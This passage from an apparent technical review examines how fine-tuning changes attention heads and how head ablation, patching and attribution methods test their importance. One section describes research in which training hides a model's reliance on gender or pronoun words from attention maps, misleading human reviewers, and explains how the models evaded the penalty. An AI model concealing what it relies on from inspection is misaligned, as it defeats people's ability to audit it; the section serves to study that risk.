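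Gino Brunner and colleagues used this fact to split an attention pattern into a part that has no effect and the remainder, which they called effective attention. They computed it by projecting each row onto the null space and subtracting the projection from the row. In the three-token example, both rows become (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). Effective weights can be negative and don't have to sum to 1, so cosine similarity still applies, but measures that need a probability distribution, such as entropy and KL divergence, do not.

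Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, fine-tuned BERT on five language tasks with texts of up to 128 tokens, then repeated the analyses from the 2019 BERT study by Kovaleva and colleagues with both ordinary and effective attention. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, 43% of ordinary attention patterns had vertical stripes, which typically mean that many tokens attend to the same separator, compared with 14% of effective attention patterns. The share of patterns with blocks of attention inside each sentence rose from 4.5% with ordinary attention to 32.6% with effective attention. The shares changed much less on a sentiment task with single sentences. The program that sorted the patterns was trained on 400 hand-labelled ordinary ones, so its classification of effective attention is less certain.

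Effective attention and norm-based analysis both indicate that the separator matters less than its attention weights suggest. They give different results for the special token at the start of the input, which BERT's classifier reads. Sun and Marasović found that effective attention to this token was about as strong as ordinary attention, while Kobayashi and colleagues found that the token contributed little.

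Sun and Marasović also repeated the before-and-after comparison, using the same cosine measure as the 2019 study. The last two layers changed most, as they had with ordinary attention. Sun and Marasović expected this result and treated it as a check on their method.

The result makes it less likely that the late-layer changes in the 2019 study were only in the part of the pattern that has no effect. It does not answer the objection that small changes in early layers accumulate with depth. Effective attention is also less reliable for comparing the two models when their value vectors differ. In the example, if fine-tuning reversed the values to 3, 2 and 1, the row (0, 1, 0) would still give an output of 2, but its effective attention would change from (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) to (0.43, 0.29, 0.14). If fine-tuning instead doubled every value vector, the output would double but the effective attention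 would stay the same.

### The debate over attention as explanation

In 2019 researchers argued over whether attention weights can explain a model's prediction. They worked mainly with small classifiers, but the arguments also apply to comparisons of fine-tuned models.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied BiLSTMs (recurrent networks that read a text in both directions) with a single attention layer just before the prediction. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

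Jain and Wallace compared attention weights in recurrent networks with a gradient-based measure of how strongly the prediction reacts to each word. The average rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In simpler models that process each word separately before attention, it was between 0.48 and 0.84. They explain the difference by the recurrent network mixing information across words before attention operates. The vector at each position can then contain information from the whole text, but the heat map displays the weight over the original word. The same problem arises in transformers, where every layer mixes information across tokens. A head in layer 20 that attends to "Mary" may be retrieving something that earlier heads copied to that position from other parts of the sentence.

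Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had received a large share of the attention. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. For many texts, the divergence between the two sets of weights was close to the maximum of 0.69. For example, a model classified a film review as negative while attending to "waste", and alternative weights that emphasised "was" gave the same score. One exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. When the model had detected it, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words are strong evidence.

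Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set them by hand, separately for each text, whereas a model computes its attention with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false, and that alternatives are easy to find for a yes-or-no classifier because it reduces a whole text to a single number.

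They proposed four tests:

- They replaced the learned attention with uniform weights. On two news datasets the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, hardly changed (0.960 instead of 0.964 on one of them), so these tasks cannot show whether attention explains anything.
- They trained eight models with different random seeds. For patients without diabetes, attention varied so much between seeds that Jain and Wallace's alternatives looked less remarkable. The reasoning is the same as for the rerun band.
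- They trained an adversary, a single model that had to match the original's predictions on all texts while attending as differently as possible. On IMDb film reviews it scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, with an average divergence of 0.405 between their attention weights.
- They gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation, and measured how much the weights helped it.

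The last test produced these F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, but the adversary's weights did worse than uniform weights on both sets of film reviews. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words matter, even though other weights could give the same predictions.

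Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention weights correlate only weakly with other importance measures. They also confirmed that adversarial attention exists for some classification tasks, and they warned against treating attention as the only faithful account of how a model connects inputs to outputs. They mainly defended attention as a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to a person but does not necessarily describe the computation.

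Whether adversarial training can produce different attention depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that it failed to do so on question answering and on inference between sentences. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so findings from yes-or-no classifiers may overstate how freely its attention can vary.

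Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, came closer to the situation in fine-tuning, because they changed attention by training. They added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the total attention on a set of forbidden words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one task, BERT had to decide from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The data were skewed so that gender helped predict the label, and accuracy was 97.2% with gender words and 95.0% without them. The penalty cut the average attention on gender words from 13.9% to 0.01%, and accuracy stayed at 97.2%. On a task where pronouns determined the label, the penalty cut attention to them from 80.8% to less than 0.001%, and accuracy fell from 100% to 99.9%. BERT scored 72.8% when the pronouns were removed,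 so the penalized model must still have been using them.

Manipulated attention maps can mislead people. Three graduate students reviewed BiLSTM predictions in which the most-attended words were highlighted. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and none with manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender and were about 96% accurate.

Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways in which the models got around the penalty. In a BiLSTM, the recurrent layer copied information from the pronouns to neighbouring words, so the model still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly when the remaining attention on pronouns was set to zero. A model without such a layer fell to about 50%. It had instead made the pronouns' vectors much longer, which offset their small weights. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so the experiment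 shows that training can hide a dependence from an attention map, but not how often this happens.

In their 2026 review, Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention gives a partial but valuable signal. They recommend using attention maps to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with interventions such as head ablation. This approach seems right for comparisons of fine-tuned models too.

### Contextual recall

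*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* traces how fine-tuning changes a head's value and output weights, in models small enough to analyse completely. The models must infer from examples which kind of fact to supply. Given "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," they should continue with "Greece", without being told that the relevant fact is the country.

The researchers first trained a two-layer transformer on artificial sequences about one subject at a time, in which the surrounding tokens indicated the type of fact. The model learned the facts but had near-zero accuracy on the new prompts. After they fine-tuned it on prompts about half of the subjects, it also succeeded on the other half. They interpret this as the model learning a new way to access facts it already had.

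The mechanism was found in a model with one layer, three heads and no MLPs, where an explicit relation token, such as one for "country", replaced the indirect cues. Two of the heads produce the answer. The subject head lowers the score of every attribute that does not belong to the subject. For the Parthenon, it lowers "Italy" and "Canada" but not "Greece". The relation head raises the scores of all attributes of the relevant type, here all countries. "Greece" is the only country that the subject head does not lower, so it becomes the answer.

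Fine-tuning barely changed the subject head's combined value-and-output weights, so the stored facts remained in place. The relation head's rewritten weights link each country to all the others, so the head can infer the type of fact from the examples. The evidence for this is plots of part of the weight matrices, with no numerical measure of the change. The researchers also note that a different random seed can produce a different mechanism.

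An attention map of the finished model would still show a difference, because the relation head's attention moved too, from the relation token to the example answers. But their mathematical analysis suggests that the value-and-output weights change first. At the start of fine-tuning, these weights respond only to relation tokens, which the new prompts don't contain. Moving the head's attention between tokens therefore doesn't affect its output, so the first training step leaves the query and key weights unchanged. That step does change the value-and-output weights, which begin to link attributes of the same type. The head's output is then different, but its attention pattern is the same as before. Its attention starts to shift towards the example answers only in the second step.

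The analysis starts from idealised weights that the researchers constructed by hand, and it follows only one or two large training steps. Real fine-tuning changes all the weights together, so it is probably rare for a head's output to change while its attention pattern stays exactly the same. A large change in output with a small change in pattern is more plausible.

### Two opposite errors

To separate the two kinds of change, write A for the base model's attention pattern and F for the matrix of vectors f(x), and A′ and F′ for the same quantities after fine-tuning. The change in the head's output is

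A′F′ − AF = (A′ − A)F + A′(F′ − F)

The term (A′ − A)F is the part due to the changed attention pattern, and A′(F′ − F) is the part due to the changed vectors. The split is not unique, since one could also use F′ in the first term and A in the second. If the two versions differ greatly, the pattern and the vectors changed together and their effects cannot be cleanly separated. The vectors can also change because earlier layers changed, even if the head's own weights stayed the same.

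A changed attention pattern does not imply a changed effect, because A′ − A can be large while (A′ − A)F is close to zero. This happens when attention moves between sinks, between tokens with nearly identical vectors, or along the null space of V.

Conversely, an unchanged attention pattern does not show that a head does what it did before. In the earlier example of a head with a weight of 0.9 on a comma and 0.1 on a name, suppose fine-tuning reverses the direction of the name's vector without changing its length. If the vector used to raise the name's score as the next token, it now lowers it. The head's output has moved by a distance of 1, twice the length of the name's original contribution. The attention map is unchanged, and so is the norm-based map, which still gives 0.09 for the comma and 0.5 for the name. To detect the change, a researcher has to compare the output vectors themselves.

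## Whether the heads that change most are the ones that matter

A large change in a head's attention pattern, or even in its output, does not show that the answer depends on that head. Li and colleagues tested whether the parts of a model that change most also have the most influence. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models, from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Llama-2-7B (7 billion), on six datasets. The tasks were classifying reviews as positive or negative (Yelp and SST-2), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and CoQA), and translating English sentences into French (KDE4 and Tatoeba). For each layer, they estimated how much the task depended on it and compared that estimate with how much the layer's attention had changed.

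### Edge attribution patching

Activation patching is the direct way to measure importance. It uses a clean text and a corrupted version that lacks the information the task depends on. The researcher runs the model on the clean text, replaces one internal value with its value from the corrupted run, and records how much worse the answer gets. Each value needs its own run, so it is slow to test edges, which connect the output of one component to the input of a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

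Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. Li and colleagues score the edge from component u to component v as

S(u→v) = | Eₓ[ Δa · ∇L(x) ] |

L is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the best wrong one. Δa is u's clean contribution to v's input minus its corrupted contribution, ∇L(x) is the gradient of L with respect to v's input on the clean text x, and Eₓ averages over examples. The score multiplies how far corruption moves the signal on this edge by how sensitive L is to a move in that direction. If Δa is (0.5, −0.2) and the gradient is (3, 1), the dot product is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, so EAP predicts that corrupting the edge would lower L by 1.3.

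The score is the absolute value of an edge's average effect, so an edge that adds 1 to the lead on half the examples and subtracts 1 on the other half scores zero. An edge that consistently lowers the lead scores as high as one that consistently raises it by the same amount.

EAP is a linear approximation and can be inaccurate. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores correlated only weakly with the results of real patching (R² = 0.27) and overestimated the effects about twofold. EAP can also miss an effect. If an answer gets worse only once the signal has moved halfway to its corrupted value, the gradient at the clean text is zero, and so is the score, even though full corruption would ruin the answer. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this failure and the usual remedy, EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the clean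 and corrupted values.

The scores also depend on which texts are used. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) computed exact patching effects for every edge of GPT-2 small on sentences like the Mary and John example. Even these exact effects varied widely from one sentence to the next, and EAP added further error. Small changes to the data or settings produced very different circuits.

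### Importance in few layers, change in many

Li and colleagues corrupted their texts by replacing the words that carry the sentiment, the answer in the passage, or the whole English sentence with a placeholder. On GPT-2 small, other placeholders gave similar edge rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.72. That correlation covers all edges, so it does not measure how many of the highest-ranked edges stay at the top.

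They then selected the 400 highest-scoring edges for each model and task. When they set every other edge to zero, the models kept at least 90% of their performance. When they corrupted the 400 edges by real patching, performance fell by 79 to 86%. Corrupting 400 random edges, averaged over 20 draws, reduced it by 44 to 67%. The table lists the performance drop for the top edges first and for the random edges second.

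| Model | Sentiment (Yelp) | Questions (SQuAD) | Translation (KDE4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85% / 61% | 80% / 55% | 80% / 67% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 83% / 59% | 82% / 55% | 84% / 56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81% / 61% | 86% / 52% | 82% / 44% |
| Llama-2-7B | 81% / 58% | 84% / 52% | 79% / 54% |

Corrupting 400 random edges removed a surprisingly large share of performance, more than half. Llama-2-7B has about 1.6 million edges, so 400 random ones would include on average only 0.1 of the top 400. A loss that large is hard to reconcile with the model keeping 90% of its performance after losing nearly all its edges. The gap of 13 to 38 points between top and random edges is better evidence for the ranking than the 79 to 86% for the top edges alone.

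Li and colleagues measured the attention change in each layer as the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned patterns, averaged over rows, texts and heads. They measured each layer's importance by adding up the scores of its edges among the top 400. To measure how widely each quantity spreads over the layers, they divided the entropy of the layers' shares by its largest possible value. This normalised entropy, H, is 1 if all layers have equal shares and 0 if one layer has everything. For importance, H was between 0.40 and 0.74, which in a 16-layer model such as Llama-3.2-1B corresponds to an even spread over about 3 to 8 layers. H was higher for the attention change, so fine-tuning altered attention in many layers while the task depended on few.

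Li and colleagues describe the correlation between a layer's attention change and its importance as weak. They give no coefficient and base the claim on side-by-side plots of the two quantities. The entropies can't replace a coefficient, because they don't measure whether the same layers rank high on both quantities. For example, if four layers have importance shares of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and attention-change shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropies are 0.58 and 0.92, but the layers rank in the same order on both.

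Comparing whole layers can also hide a relation between how much individual heads change and how much they matter. Suppose the one important head in a 12-head layer changes by 1.2 and the others not at all, while every head in another layer changes by 0.2. The second layer has the larger average change (0.2 against 0.1), although the head that changed most is the important one. The study therefore shows that a changed layer can be unimportant, but not how well a head's change predicts its importance.

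The size of the attention change is another reason for caution. The average KL divergence was about 7 to 10 nats in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with less than 1 in Llama-2-7B. A divergence of 7 means that tokens the base model attended to typically kept about a thousandth of their weight. Fine-tuning may have redirected attention that much, but weights that round to almost zero could also have inflated the figure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks include no demanding reasoning, so the relation could differ in models trained to write long solutions.

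Importance did help predict side effects. Fine-tuning on one task generally lowered performance on tasks of a different kind, and the drop was larger when the two tasks' important components overlapped more. The correlation coefficients the study reports, such as 0.5 for GPT-2 small, are for this comparison. When Li and colleagues froze the shared components during fine-tuning, performance on the other task improved in all nine combinations they tried, by 2% to 84% relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

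### Induction heads among the important heads

Li and colleagues also checked whether the important heads included induction heads, a well-studied type that continues repeated patterns. If A B appeared earlier in a text and the current token is A, an induction head attends to B and makes B more likely to come next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector.

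Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify induction heads by giving the model a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of language doesn't help predict the second half, but looking back at the first half does. To count as an induction head, a head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and its output must raise that token's logit.

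Li and colleagues used sequences of 50 random tokens, repeated once, and measured only the first condition. Their list could therefore contain heads that attend to the right token but don't promote it. They measured the list's overlap with the attention heads that touch at least one of the top 400 edges, dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. The overlap ranged from 0%, for Llama-2-7B on SST-2 and both translation datasets, to 16.7%, for GPT-2 small on CoQA. Three of the four models had their highest overlap on question answering, which Li and colleagues link to the need to find the answer in the passage.

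These percentages are misleading because the lists differ so much in length. GPT-2 small on CoQA had 24 induction heads and 109 important heads, so the overlap could not have exceeded 22%. An overlap of 16.7% means 19 of the 24 induction heads were important. But 109 of the model's 144 heads were important, so about 18 of 24 randomly chosen heads would have been too. On SST-2, only 2 of the 24 induction heads were important, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

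The same calculation puts the overlap below chance in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, so induction heads matter less than a typical head for most of these tasks. The one clear exception is Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, where about 10 of 15 induction heads are on the list of important heads, compared with 4 expected by chance. Being on the list means little for a head of GPT-2 small, since three quarters of that model's heads are on it.

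The random-token test may also miss relevant heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy individual tokens from "concept-level" induction heads, which copy whole words or phrases as units of meaning. They found that the concept-level heads are responsible for word-by-word translation, while the token-level heads are vital for copying nonsense. A test with random tokens finds the token-level heads, which may help explain why there was no overlap on translation in Llama-2-7B.

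### Forgetting under SFT and RL

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) examined individual heads instead of layers in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task, and RL often causes less of it than SFT. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then trained the resulting model further with a variant of GRPO.

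To find each model's circuit, they gave every head a mask value between 0 and 1. At 0 the head keeps its output for the original question, and at 1 that output is replaced with the head's output for a modified question, such as one about a different molecule. An optimiser adjusted the masks to make the model give the modified question's answer while replacing as few heads as possible. The heads with high mask values form the circuit.

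The base model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 heads. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads and kept 52% of the base circuit, while the RL model's had about 296 and kept 68%. Where the models scored highest on the new task, the RL model kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base circuit than the SFT model. This fits the idea that RL causes less forgetting because it disturbs existing mechanisms less.

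With circuits this large, much of the overlap occurs by chance. A random set of 265 heads would contain 46% of the base circuit, and a random set of 296 would contain 51%. The SFT circuit is only 6 points above chance, and the RL circuit is 17 points above. Some of the apparent loss may also come from the mask search, which can select different heads on each run. Repeating the search on the base model would show how much. The comparison also covers only one model, and it compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL.

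Rojas Nunez and colleagues then asked whether training mostly altered the heads that mattered most. They measured a head's necessity by how much the log-probability of the answer fell when they disrupted the head, and its change by how much its mask value differed from the base model's. The correlation between the two was close to zero, at −0.125 for SFT (p = 0.12) and 0.022 for RL. Li and colleagues do not report this correlation.

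This correlation does not quite test whether the heads that change most are the ones that matter, though. It uses the change in a head's mask value, which reflects the head's role in the circuit, rather than the change in its attention pattern. The change is also signed, so increases and decreases can cancel out. If training moved the mask values of two important heads by +0.8 and −0.8 and left two unimportant heads alone, the correlation between importance and change would be zero, even though importance perfectly predicts which heads change. A near-zero coefficient rules out a consistent tendency to strengthen or weaken the important heads, but the size of the change could still depend on importance. Correlating importance with the absolute change would show whether it does.

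### Rewired connections

The two studies described so far mostly tested whether changed components matter. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, studied how the set of important components changes. They chose mathematical tasks that the base model did badly, such as arithmetic, least common multiples and continuing number sequences. Their main model, Pythia-1.4B, correctly answered 18.3% of addition and subtraction problems with numbers up to 300 before LoRA fine-tuning, and about 78% afterward.

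At successive checkpoints during training, Wang, Hu and colleagues used EAP-IG to find the 5% of edges that mattered most, and counted how many edges and nodes (heads and MLPs) had entered or left the circuit since the previous checkpoint. Relative to initial circuit size, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes in the three tasks they highlight. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, while the early layers changed little. Edges also changed more than nodes in two larger models and under full fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by rewiring connections rather than by adding components.

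Part of this difference comes from the counting method. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so a head could lose 19 of its 20 edges and still count as unchanged. In GPT-2 small, about 1.2% of the edges involved 109 of the 144 heads, so a circuit with 5% of the edges has few nodes left to add.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested whether knowing where the changes occurred could improve fine-tuning. They ran LoRA again with a larger inner dimension in the five layers whose edges had changed most. On arithmetic with numbers up to 300, the model scored 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they enlarged five random layers and 78.4% for ordinary LoRA with more parameters in total. On number sequences, it scored 92.2%, compared with 81.7% for random layers. The selected layers also had their own learning rate, usually a higher one, so the gain is evidence for choosing layers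 this way only if the random layers were trained the same way.

This result does not contradict the finding by Li and colleagues, because the two studies looked at different kinds of change. Wang, Hu and colleagues selected layers in which the importance of edges had changed, while Li and colleagues measured changes in attention patterns. A change in importance is much closer to the evidence needed to support a claim about a new ability. The tasks Wang, Hu and colleagues used are also closer to reasoning than sentiment or translation, though each requires a short final answer rather than a written solution.

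### Why change and importance come apart

A head's attention pattern depends on its own query and key weights, W, and on the residual stream it reads, x. If P(W, x) is the pattern they produce, and W′ and x′ are the weights and the stream after fine-tuning, the change is

P(W′, x′) − P(W, x) = [P(W′, x′) − P(W, x′)] + [P(W, x′) − P(W, x)]

The first bracket is active change, which comes from the head's own weights. The second is passive change, which comes from changes in the input the head receives from earlier layers. The name mover head whose weight on "Mary" fell from 0.55 to 0.28 changed only passively. To compute the middle term, P(W, x′), a researcher has to run the base model's head on the fine-tuned model's stream, which means copying weights from one model into the other.

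Passive change occurs even in components whose weights are frozen. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, froze some feed-forward neurons while fine-tuning the rest of a language model on 150 invented facts, then traced why the frozen neurons' inputs had changed. Attention accounted for 49% of the change, trainable feed-forward neurons for 27%, and the altered outputs of other frozen neurons for 24%. The study measured neurons, but attention heads read the same residual stream.

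Weight changes are a poor guide to where a model behaves differently. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised in mathematics with the general version on identical texts. They ranked channels, the individual output dimensions of each weight matrix, once by how much their values differed and once by how much their weights differed. Only 3.8 to 5.6% of the channels in the top 1% of one ranking were also in the top 1% of the other, compared with 1% expected by chance.

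A head may also be important without changing during fine-tuning. For example, a previous-token head always attends to the token just before the current one. *APP* (2025) notes that such a head has the same attention pattern on any text, yet can be essential to a task. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads. If fine-tuning makes a model better at copying from a passage, the previous-token head can stay the same, in which case a map of changed attention will not show it.

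More generally, the most important heads may not change the most because importance measures how much the model would lose without a head, while training changes weights according to how much a small adjustment would help. Removing a head that already does its job well would hurt the model a lot, but adjusting it would help very little. Adjusting a head with little influence can help more, because a small change may make it useful.

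How much a head changes should be a better guide to how much it matters when fine-tuning can only turn heads up or down. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) does this for text classification by training one weight per head. Two heads in layer 15 received large positive weights on every dataset, while most heads changed substantially on only one. For instance, one head attended only to the "Phishing" tokens on a dataset about websites, and had a noisy attention pattern on the others. With this method, a large weight is direct evidence that the head was useful in training. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the heads and MLPs together, so a change in a head's attention pattern isn't direct evidence that the head is useful.

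## Removing heads to test what they do

Head ablation is the most direct way to test whether a head is useful. A researcher keeps the model's weights unchanged but overwrites the output of one or more heads before it reaches the residual stream, then measures how much performance drops. The drop is an estimate of what those heads contribute.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from an English–French translation model and from a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first removed one head at a time. In the part of the translation model that reads the English sentence, removing a head changed the translation score significantly for only 8 of 96 heads, and for 4 of those 8 the score improved. They then removed heads cumulatively, starting with those that seemed least important. They could remove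 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable drop in performance, but performance fell sharply when they removed more.

Almost any single head could be removed without hurting performance, but the model needed to keep most of its heads. Michel and colleagues call a head whose removal does no harm "redundant given the rest of the model", though such a head may still have a function.

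### The steps of an ablation experiment

A careful ablation has four steps:

1. Split the test examples into a discovery set and a held-out set.
2. On the discovery set, remove each head in turn and select the few whose removal does the most harm.
3. Remove the selected heads on the held-out set and measure the loss again.
4. Compare this loss with that from matched controls, which are randomly chosen heads, equal in number and drawn from the same layers.

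The held-out set matters because picking the heads with the largest measured effects favors heads whose effects were overestimated by chance. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The five largest measurements would average about 0.11 nats, but the same five heads would average close to zero on new examples.

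The controls matter because removing almost anything does some harm, especially in early layers, whose output every later layer reads.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

The researcher also has to choose what to replace the head's output with. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of reference texts, and resampling ablation uses the head's output on another text.

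A head's output on a text x is μ + δ(x), where μ is its average output and δ(x) is the part that depends on the text. Zero ablation removes both parts, mean ablation removes only δ(x), and resampling replaces δ(x) with the δ of another text.

Removing a head's mean output μ causes problems because μ was present on every training text, and the later layers adapted to it. Suppose a head's output along some direction is 10.5 when a statement is true and 9.5 when it is false. The information is in the difference of 1, but zero ablation moves the value by about 10, to a point that no text produces. The model's answer may then get worse because the later layers received an unusual input, even if they never used the information.

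Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the value that the ablation inserts, m is the midpoint between the values for the true and the false statement, and Δ is the other statement's value minus this statement's own. The dose is +1 for the intact model, 0 when the inserted value carries no information about truth, and −1 when the ablation inserts the other statement's value. The dose that a method gives depends on the data. For the true statement in the example, mean ablation inserts about 10, which gives a dose of 0. Resampling from a text with a value of 9.7 gives −0.6, and resampling from another true statement gives +1, which removes nothing. Zero ablation gives −20.

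Zeroing a head also tends to shorten the residual stream. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the stream by a factor proportional to its length (layer normalisation), so shortening the stream amplifies what remains. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this factor for one late head of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The factor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resampling ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the factor fixed.

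Mean ablation and resampling also have weaknesses. If a head does the same useful thing on every text, mean ablation preserves its contribution and finds no effect. The average can also be a value that the head never produces. Resampling always inserts a real output, but that output may not fit the rest of the text, and a single draw is noisy. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation, so it interprets large effects only as evidence that the model needs the heads, as tested by removing them completely.

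### A coding error that removes a mixture of heads

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examined how much a result on GPT-2 small depends on details of how heads are removed, and found that the largest problem was in the code. Each of the model's 12 heads per layer computes 64 numbers at each token. The attention block joins the heads' numbers into a list of 768 and multiplies it by the output weights to get the 768 numbers that go into the residual stream. To remove one head, the code has to set its 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication.

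Huang audited an existing program that tried to remove one head by setting 64 numbers to zero after the multiplication that combines the heads' outputs. The list of outputs has 768 entries both before and after this multiplication, so the program runs without an error message. But each entry afterward is a mixture of all 12 heads, so the program deleted a twelfth of the block's combined output and left most of the chosen head's contribution in place.

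Huang compared the two versions on a copying task, in which the model is given four random words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. An induction head would help with this. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the faulty and correct versions had a correlation of r = 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again shared no heads.

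Huang does not estimate how often published studies contain this error. A short test can catch it by checking that the code changes only the chosen head's 64 numbers in the input to the multiplication, and that switching the ablation off restores the original output exactly.

### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy is a poor measure of how much an ablation harms a model that gets nearly everything wrong or nearly everything right. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on sums such as 7 + 12, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there. It scored 99.5% on the copying task. A large enough harm would lower that score, but a model can become much less confident in the right word and still rank it first.

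Huang therefore measured log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. The average was −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 nats on arithmetic, which correspond to probabilities of about 44% and 1 in 1,700. If removing a head lowers the log-probability by 0.4 nats, the probability of the right word falls from 44% to about 29%. Accuracy stays the same as long as no other word has a probability above 29%.

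Floors can be especially misleading in comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version. Suppose the base model solves 1% of a set of problems and the fine-tuned model solves 40%. Removing a certain head lowers the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 15 points and the base model's by 1 point. The head seems to have become important during training, but the base model's accuracy could not have fallen by more than 1 point. Log-probability can still fall in both models, but a change in the probability of an answer the model was never going to give is not the loss of an ability.

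### Selected heads against matched controls

Huang generated 200 copying examples, used half of them to select the five heads with the largest effects, and measured those heads on the other half. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost identical on the two halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. On the held-out half, removing one of the selected heads worsened the model's predictions by an average of 0.412 nats.

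As controls, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets matched by layer. The random sets averaged 0.029 nats and the layer-matched sets 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412, so p = 1/1,001 in both comparisons. The controls needed no extra runs because Huang had already measured every head separately. The figures are therefore averages over single removals and do not show what happens when all five heads are removed at once.

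The five heads clearly matter for copying, but they may matter for every task. To test this, Huang subtracted their effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so removing one of the heads also worsened arithmetic by about 0.27 nats. Random sets of heads had an average difference of 0.011, but they varied so much that 0.139 was not unusual (p = 0.078). A preplanned rerun with 500 examples per task gave a difference of only 0.056 (p = 0.274). On DistilGPT2, the heads were specific to copying, with a difference of 0.492 (p = 0.001).

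Three of the five heads are in the first layer of GPT-2 small and one is in the second, which also suggests a general role. Heads in the first layer cannot be induction heads, because induction heads depend on an earlier layer, but they may supply information that induction heads use.

Arithmetic was not an ideal comparison, because GPT-2 small cannot do it. A task the model does well would better show whether the heads support other abilities. Huang also used only zero ablation, so part of the 0.412 nats could come from the unfamiliar state this creates.

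### A ladder of causal claims

Huang ranks claims about a head by how much they assert:

1. Correlation: the head's behaviour varies with the task or with performance on it.
2. Decodability: someone can read task-relevant information from the head's output, for instance by training a small classifier on it.
3. Intervention effect: changing or removing the head changes the answer, by more than matched controls do.
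4. Specific causal contribution: the effect is particular to this task.
5. Mechanistic role: the head performs an identified step of the computation.

The results on GPT-2 small support the third claim but not the fourth. A heat map of changed attention, even alongside a higher test score, supports only the first. Establishing a head's mechanistic role takes experiments beyond ablation, such as patching in the head's outputs from other texts to see what information it carries.

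### Self-repair

A head may have contributed even if removing it causes only a small loss in performance, because later parts of the model can make up for its absence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this compensation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

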